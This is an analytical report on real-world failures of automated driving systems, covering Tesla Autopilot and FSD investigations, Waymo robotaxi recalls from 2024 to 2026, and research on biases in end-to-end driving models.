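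The NTSB describes Autopilot's cruise control as slowing the car for slower vehicles ahead. Recognising a trailer that crosses the road side-on is a different task, so a neural network was not necessarily at fault, and the cause is left unassigned.

The investigators found that the owner's manual limited Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to attentive drivers on roads with entry and exit ramps. The highway at Williston had ordinary junctions, but the car's software classified it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. Tesla had described an operational design domain in the manual but had not enforced it in the software.

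The software used the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel as a measure of his attention. Above 45 mph, one to five minutes could pass before its first reminder. The driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot, according to EHS Today (2017).

The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation as the probable causes, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance. It recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from switching on such systems where they are not designed to work (ETSC, *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, 2017). In 2019 another Tesla drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. In its investigation of that crash, the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where drivers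 could use the system as a contributing factor.

### Cameras alone, and braking for no visible reason

Tesla's cars combined cameras with a forward radar until mid-2021, when Tesla began to rely on cameras alone. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly from radio echoes, but it gives only a coarse picture of what reflected them. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio.

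Musk's argument has some merit. When two sensors disagree, the software has to decide which one to use, and radar also picks up echoes from bridges and metal signs. But cameras and radar tend to fail in different conditions. Sun glare does not affect radar, and fog and dust scatter radio waves far less than light.

Soon after the change, owners began to complain of "phantom braking", in which their cars lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many described sunny weather and shadows on the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By the time it ended in June 2026, Tesla and the regulator had counted about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

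None of the incidents involved a collision. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes. Tesla issued software updates in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

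The timing in Tesla's data partly matched the move to cameras alone, but complaints also rose with news coverage. A network may have mistaken shadows for obstacles, with no radar left to check its output against. A learned component is therefore a likely cause, but neither Tesla nor the regulator has confirmed this.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

When Tesla dropped radar, it added software called degradation detection, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), into four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or dust with FSD engaged. In one of them, on 28 November 2023, the car killed a pedestrian.

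By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The finding about vehicles ahead appears to cover only the additional crashes, since the fatal one involved a pedestrian.

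Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it filed its report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA is examining numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to NHTSA (2025).

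On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance from glare. This presumably means that the network receives the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail that ordinary processing discards in very bright and very dark areas. It cannot recover detail lost when a pixel reaches its maximum value or when fog scatters light before it reaches the lens.

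NHTSA's investigation has moved to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, and the agency is checking six more incidents, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, with replies due by 12 August, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The letter does not disclose the document's contents. So far the agency has stated concerns but has not announced that it found a defect.

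### Why a system is a poor judge of its own sight

The simplest way for a system to judge its own reliability is to use the confidence scores its networks already produce, but these scores cover only the objects the networks report. When a detector misses a car in fog, its output is the same as for an empty road. Networks can also be overconfident about the objects they do report, as the laboratory tests of vehicles in odd poses showed.

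Engineers can also add a detector for unfamiliar input. It compares an image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The detector works better for strange objects than for glare. Tesla's fleet must have filmed low sun many times, so an image in which glare hides the pedestrian can still resemble the training data.

A third approach is to train a separate monitor to recognise poor visibility. Tesla's degradation detection is very probably of this kind, which would make the safeguard against a network's failures a learned component too. NHTSA asked the kind of questions about it that apply to a trained classifier. For each of two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it requested the size of the training set, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the alarm threshold, and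 the counts of right and wrong answers.

A monitor that uses the same cameras can fail together with the network it watches. If glare has wiped out part of the image, neither has the missing information. The training labels can be a common weakness too. A person who labels a hazy picture may not notice the car hidden in it, and may therefore mark the road as empty and the view as good. What matters is how the monitor performs at the moments when perception fails:

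chance of a failure without warning = chance that perception fails × chance that the monitor stays silent when perception fails

In an invented example, perception fails on one in 1,000 stretches of road with poor visibility, and the monitor gives no warning on 10 per cent of all such stretches. If the two errors are unrelated, perception fails without warning on one stretch in 10,000. If the same thin haze causes both, the monitor might miss 60 per cent of perception failures. Failures without warning would then be six times as common, although the monitor would still give a warning on about 90 per cent of all stretches with poor visibility.

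Tesla's estimate that the update "may have affected" three of nine crashes is a rare published figure for a monitor in production cars. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them. The nine crashes came to light because the detector in use had failed to give a timely warning, so they exclude every case in which it worked. The figure therefore measures how much the update improves on the hardest cases, not how often the new detector works overall. With so few crashes, the true share for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent.

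A correct warning can also come too late. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car travels about 73 metres before the brakes act and another 60 metres before it stops. A warning about a stationary obstacle therefore has to arrive roughly four and a half seconds before the car would reach it. In fog that hides everything beyond 100 metres, the obstacle becomes visible too late, so a monitor has to react to the fog itself.

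Engineers could set the monitor to warn earlier and more often, but drivers learn to ignore frequent false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked what studies supported this change. It has also asked how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether doing so led the system to miss more real hazards. A fix that raised the threshold for braking could well have that effect.

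### Red lights, wrong lanes and rail crossings

Some of FSD's errors have causes other than poor visibility. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covering about 2.9 million cars. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The rows below show the agency's breakdown of the main types of violation, and they overlap because some complaints alleged several.

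| Alleged violation | Drivers' complaints | Companies' crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The crash reports are stronger evidence than the complaints, because Tesla itself reported that FSD was engaged. In all six red-light crashes, the car entered the junction against the signal, and in at least some it appeared to have stopped completely first. Few attentive drivers would stop at a red light and then drive into traffic before it changed.

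Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. A repeatable error suggests a fixed cause, such as the layout of the signals, an error in the stored map or a shortcut the network had learned. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but a correction for one junction would not show that Tesla had removed the underlying weakness. A learned component probably caused many of these errors, because newer versions of FSD use one network for most of the driving, but NHTSA has not named a cause.

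By December 2025 the total had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency had also added rail-crossing violations to the alleged defect. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reported that the agency had already raised these violations with Tesla by September, when six drivers told NBC News of problems at crossings and NBC found seven more videos online. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025) that month urged a formal investigation.

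Reports of this kind continued in 2026. Jalopnik's *Stopping Safely At A Railroad Crossing Still Too Much* describes a video of a car driving through the lowered arms of a crossing at 23 mph in March. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) covers a driver's claim in August that FSD version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly hit a train. In both cases the driver is the source for the claim that FSD was in control. Only the car's data can settle this, even when there is video of the incident.

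### Engagement confirmed, cause unknown

The reason for a crash often remains hidden even when Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on. In 2025, a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was engaged, according to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026). In two other fatal crashes, Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes, and Tesla redacted the reasons, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases from federal filings that were also redacted. All these cases are unassigned, because knowing that a system was on does not establish that it caused the crash.

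The evidence is even weaker for a crash in Fairfield, California. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closure on Interstate 80, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Police footage confirms the car's path, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, it failed both to stop for the closure and to detect that the driver was asleep.

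### What supervision hides, and what it does to the driver

An attentive driver who brakes for a red light that FSD has missed prevents a crash, and so prevents a crash report. What reaches the record depends on the driver as well as the software:

crashes = dangerous errors by the system × share of errors that the driver fails to correct

Suppose a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors and its drivers correct 99 per cent of them, which leaves ten crashes. A later version makes only 100 such errors, but its drivers have come to trust it and correct only 90 per cent, which again leaves ten crashes. The crash count alone would not show that the software had improved tenfold while drivers were missing ten times as large a share of its errors. Phantom braking came to light without crashes because thousands of annoyed owners complained, but a driver who corrects an occasional drift may never report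 it.

The decline in attention is well known to researchers, who call it automation complacency. Long stretches without an error give the driver little to do and little reason to expect the next one. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 reported Autopilot crashes. It set aside 489, for example because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault, and sorted the remaining 467:

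- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

The agency concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them engaged. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. These figures show that a human supervisor often fails to catch an error even when there is time. The review had no comparison group, so they do not show whether drivers using Autopilot crash more often than others.

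Drivers may not have enough time to correct some FSD errors. A driver stopped at a red light, for example, has no reason to hold a foot over the brake. NHTSA is therefore examining whether sudden manoeuvres by FSD leave the driver any real chance to supervise.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and controls, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The agency opened a review of the remedy in April 2024 and, according to Digital Trends, found in a preliminary analysis that cars with the update had still crashed. Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes to monitor drivers. According to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Drivers wear sunglasses in low sun, when glare is also most likely to impair the road-facing cameras.

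## Robotaxi failures and recalls, 2023 to 2026

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct its errors, so they affect how the car drives on the street. Waymo has had to explain many of these errors publicly, because US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to file a recall report with NHTSA. The company filed at least eight such reports between February 2024 and November 2026. Waymo owns its whole fleet and fixed the cars with new software, without taking them to a garage. In most cases it had already installed the software by the time it filed.

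| Filed | Cars with the defect | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling at an angle |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into flood water |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
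| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against an officer's signal |

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank or marked it "not reported" in all six recall reports it filed up to June 2026. The known information about the causes comes from other parts of the reports, none of which mention a neural network. In 2025, however, Waymo described the main parts of its driving system as learned. A learned component is therefore a likely cause where Waymo attributed the defect to perception or prediction. Where it attributed the defect only to the car's response, it is unclear whether a learned component was the cause, since the response may have come from a network, a written rule or both.

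### A pickup, a pole and a chain

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards along a centre turn lane. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned to one side, so it hung at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, and the impacts were gentle.

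In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributed the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces that error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the vehicle towing it. Vehicles nearly always travel in the direction they point, and towed vehicles line up behind the vehicle pulling them. A network trained on ordinary traffic would have learned both patterns, and this pickup broke both for minutes. The error therefore probably came from a learned component, although Waymo did not say what path its software had predicted.

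The next recall followed a low-speed crash on 21 May 2024, when an empty car pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the stored map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface;
- perception had given the pole a low "damage score";
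- the pole lay in the car's intended path, for instance during a pull-over;
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

A damage score is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do, which lets a car drive over a plastic bag without swerving. The car had therefore detected the pole but rated it as fairly harmless to hit. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post on the recall, asks how such a rating for utility poles could have survived peer review, simulation and road testing. The four conditions suggest that a wrong score would not have affected the driving wherever the map had a hard edge or the car had no reason to pull in. Tests of the whole car would therefore have passed, and only a test of the score itself would have exposed the error. Waymo corrected both the software and the map within about two weeks.

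Waymo took longer to fix its cars' collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 that began with 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The agency cited seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022, and Waymo later told it about nine more. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes these collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them, but does not specify which. Waymo wrote that it was already working on the problem when the investigation began. The improved software reached the whole fleet in December 2024 and, by Waymo's account, made such collisions much less likely.

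### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, passed in front of it close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo first said that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. Baron reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the incident an "edge case".

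Waymo's engineers found another cause that October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes it to the interaction of two parts of the software. An older feature made cars get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most cars had by mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

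The failure could have happened even if the new predictions were at least as accurate as the old ones. The driver of a bus that is letting children off does intend to pull away shortly, and a model that predicts this sooner would trigger the older feature more often. Engineers who tested the two parts separately could have found that each worked well. A learned component probably contributed, since Waymo uses neural networks for prediction, but the company did not say whether the feature for clearing the way was learned or written by hand.

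In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix so that staying put for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. It filed the recall on 10 December and linked 12 police citations, but no collisions, to the defect.

In November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of those five cars may not have received the update yet, but that cannot explain the 20th citation, on 1 December, which the district reported in CBS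 News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district also said that Waymo had refused to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses. Austin had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026).

Human error caused at least part of one later case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the opposite side of the road. The car's software prompted remote assistance to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, also reports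 that five other vehicles passed the bus, four before the agent replied.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not describe what the agent could see. But the design let a single answer override a correct stop. Because a wrong "No" could have led to a child's death and a wrong "Yes" only to a short wait, there is a good case for requiring more evidence before a car accepts a "No". In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked for the criteria by which software or remote staff could let a car proceed despite a stopped bus.

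In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the school-bus incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can issue a citation only if a camera records the car and they act on the footage.

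A separate investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), concerns a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries. No cause has been assigned to the collision.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car drove in at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

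Perception had done the difficult part here, because the surface of a flood gives little indication of its depth. The failure lay in the choice of response. Many planners compare possible manoeuvres by adding up estimated costs:

cost of a manoeuvre = sum, over all hazards, of (chance of the harm × weight given to that harm)

In an invented example, a robotaxi's software estimates a 10 per cent chance that the water ahead is too deep and a 2 per cent chance that another car will hit the robotaxi from behind if it stops. The software multiplies each probability by a weight set by engineers and chooses the action with the lower score. A rear-end collision has a weight of 10, so stopping scores 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. If deep water has a weight of 1, driving on slowly scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the car enters the water. If deep water has a weight of 50, driving on scores 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the car stops,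 even though the detection is the same.

A ranking of this kind could explain why Waymo limited its description of the defect to faster roads, where stopping in the lane is more dangerous. The company has not said that its planner works this way. A network that generates paths may contain no list of weights. It would instead have learned a ranking of hazards from its training, in which flooded roads are probably rare, and engineers would have no single number to correct. The cause of the San Antonio failure has not been identified.

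The same weakness appears in earlier recalls. The car in the Phoenix alley detected the pole but rated it as harmless, and the cars in Austin stopped for the bus before another goal took precedence. A better detector would not have prevented either failure, so a car can still drive into the water even if its perception network scores perfectly on a detection test.

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars better at responding to water. NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to file an amended report with a full remedy. The first limits seem to have been insufficient, because Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May after cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks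 Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reported that before the launch, Waymo's software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The hazard was therefore listed, in the sense used in this report, but the failures that followed were late.

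On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with construction under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

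NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, joined by "and/or": the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The failure to recognise the zone suggests a perception error, and so probably a fault in a learned component. The wrong priority is another ranking error. Waymo did not say what kind of software set the priority, or which cause applied to which of the 13 cars.

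Waymo did not name the other hazards either, but a passenger's account suggests that merging traffic may have been one. Elliot Slade said that his car sped through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit. He recalled in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that cars were "all over the place" as the lanes merged. With traffic squeezing in from the side, software that gave the cones too little weight could have rated the empty lane behind them as the safest space available, even though the cones are there to protect people who may be working in it.

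Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in such a zone, which is valuable because it does not require a definite detection. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled more help from remote assistance.

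Even with the new software, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break.

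In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while someone clears debris ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one confused him after he moved to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. The Waymo car briefly used the shoulder until the police blocked its way. A driver who has never heard of a traffic break can work out what the police want, so the car's failure was unlike a human driver's.

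On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the agency said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo said the recent encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway service in other states but continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

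On 19 November Waymo filed its second freeway recall, this time for all 4,488 cars. It had no remedy yet beyond keeping them off freeways. The earlier recall concerned construction zones, while this one concerns closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The wider wording suggests that Waymo first defined the problem too narrowly, since lanes can also be closed without construction.

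It is hard to tell how much the June update helped. There were thirteen entries in April and May and eleven in October and November, but the fleet had grown, and Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period. The update may have cut the rate of entries considerably and still left more than a road crew would accept.

### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo's other November recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

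A red light stays visible for as long as it applies, but an officer may raise a hand for a second and require the driver to wait for a minute. Software that decides what to do from the current scene alone will therefore wait at a red light but may stop following the officer's instruction too early. A network that receives only the last few seconds of sensor data can fail in the same way once the officer has been out of view for longer than that. The software has to store the instruction separately from its detection of the officer.

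The car also needs a rule for when to discard an officer's instruction to stop. Commercial sign readers often keep a sign in memory until the car has passed it, but an officer's signal has no such end point. While hidden from the car, the officer may have waved it on or left. A car that never discarded the instruction would block the junction, and the Cruise car that hit a bus in 2023 showed the danger of relying too long on old information about something out of sight. A reasonable rule would be to wait until the officer reappears and gives a new signal, or until the car has a clear view of where the officer stood and detects no one there.

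Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. The system had dropped the officer's signal when a van went past, an error a human driver would be unlikely to make. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether a network or a written rule caused the error.

### One program in thousands of cars

Many of these failures came in clusters. Two cars hit the same pickup within minutes, five drove past ramp closure signs on one day, and seven entered closed lanes on another. Every Waymo car has the same software, so a scene that causes one car to fail can cause the next to fail too, even if such scenes are rare. Waymo called the position of the towed pickup "exceptionally rare", and it probably was.

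In an invented example, ten human drivers pass each of many lane closures, and each driver has an independent 1 in 100 chance of entering the closed lane by mistake. Ten robotaxis running the same software pass the same closures, and the software misreads one layout in 100. Both groups average 0.1 wrong entries per closure. At least one human driver enters the closed lane at about one closure in ten, and three or more do so at about one in 9,000. All ten robotaxis enter the closed lane at an average of one closure in 100, and none do at the rest.

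Real cars fall somewhere between these extremes, because each arrives at a slightly different moment, in different traffic and light. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation r, which is 0 if the cars' errors are unrelated and 1 if the cars always fail together. The number of separate tests that n cars passing the same closure are worth is then:

separate tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

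For ten cars and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Ten correct passes at one closure therefore provide slightly less evidence than two independent tests, and ten wrong entries may reveal only one flaw.

Human errors can also be correlated. A badly placed sign misleads many drivers, and the drivers who passed the bus in Austin may have been copying one another. But people differ in experience and caution, and those behind can see the first driver get into trouble. Robotaxis could have an advantage, since an operator can in principle warn the whole fleet as soon as one car has a problem. Several minutes passed between the two collisions with the towed pickup, which might have been long enough for a warning, but Waymo did not mention one in its report to NHTSA.

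The cars share driving software and a stored map, and they depend on the same remote staff. A mistake in the map of a street affects every car that drives there, and a new software release can change the behaviour of the whole fleet within weeks, as happened with the school buses.

During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). None of Waymo's eight recalls covers these stalls, and there is no evidence that a network misread anything, so the cause has not been established. One plausible explanation is that the cars were waiting in a queue for remote assistance. A power cut turns off many traffic lights at once, and cars that can handle a single junction without working lights may still send a request for human confirmation.

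Suppose ten staff each need half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send ten requests a minute, and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the rate to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes ten minutes to reach a person. Meanwhile, the car stands in the road, where it may block other robotaxis that then send more requests.

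Stopping to request remote assistance is a sensible precaution for one car with an unfamiliar problem, but it can jam a city's streets when hundreds of cars do it at once. The June 2026 freeway remedy also relied on more remote assistance, so if a large closure left many cars needing help at the same time, the same kind of queue could form on a freeway.

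## Driving models that plan and explain in one network, 2022 to 2026

In some of the robotaxi failures, the parts of the software worked as designed, and the error came from how engineers had connected them. End-to-end models, which are trained as a single network, have fewer such connections. Some recent models also output a written reason for each manoeuvre.

### The case for a single network

The Uber crash in Tempe illustrates the developers' argument. A hand-written rule discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever the software reclassified her. In a network trained as a whole, no engineer decides which information reaches the planning part. If a person's sideways movement helps predict the right path, training strengthens the connections that carry that information. The training data still have to include people who cross mid-block, but engineers don't have to foresee how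 an unstable label might corrupt a forecast.

NVIDIA similarly argues in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that training its driving model jointly removes the hand-made interfaces and lets developers improve the whole system by adding data. The company concedes that end-to-end models remain fragile in rare, dangerous situations, where training examples are scarce. It therefore builds on a model that has already learned from images and text.

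*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fallen tree across the lane, which few driving recordings contain. A model with general knowledge could still recognise the obstacle, detect that the next lane is clear, and infer from the dashed line that it may change lanes. A system of written rules can do this only if its rules cover the case, and the recalls show how often engineers fail to anticipate such cases.

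However, a network whose inputs are not restricted can learn to rely on the wrong information, as the network in Pomerleau's van did when it steered by the grass.

### A steering cue in the navigation data

Scores on the public leaderboard of the CARLA simulator rose from under 20 to over 70 in two years. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found this progress puzzling in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*. The leading models had learned by imitating fixed recordings, without the shifted camera views that teach a network to recover from steering errors. Small errors should have built up, yet the simulated cars completed most of their routes.

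The explanation was in the navigation data. The simulator gives each car a series of target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The expert driver in the training data always passed through these points, so the networks learned to steer towards the next one. When Jaeger and colleagues forced a car out of its lane, its planned path bent towards the nearest target point. Following that path brought the car back to the lane centre and removed the accumulated error.

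To measure the effect of target points, researchers trained two versions of TransFuser, a widely used model. The version with target points completed 84 per cent of its routes on average. The version that received only commands such as "turn right" completed 56 per cent, and adding shifted and rotated camera views did not raise that figure.

The cue fails when the next target point lies beyond a bend. Two leading models then steer straight towards it and cut the corner across the opposing lane. TransFuser mapped the road quite accurately in a separate output, but its planner received an average over the whole scene, which discards where things are. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the average with a method that preserves positions. Route completion rose to 93 per cent, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted views reduced these collisions to 0.10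 per kilometre.

The models also benefited from accidental caution. The expert drove at one of four speeds, but when it was unclear whether the car would have to stop, TransFuser often planned a speed in between, which left more time to react. When the researchers had a network choose the single most likely speed instead, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre.

The simulator regularly supplies the lane's position, so a high score on this test does not show that a model can find its lane from sensor data. A real car could get similar points from an accurate map, but it would then be exposed to map errors and unmapped lane closures.

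### Planning without cameras

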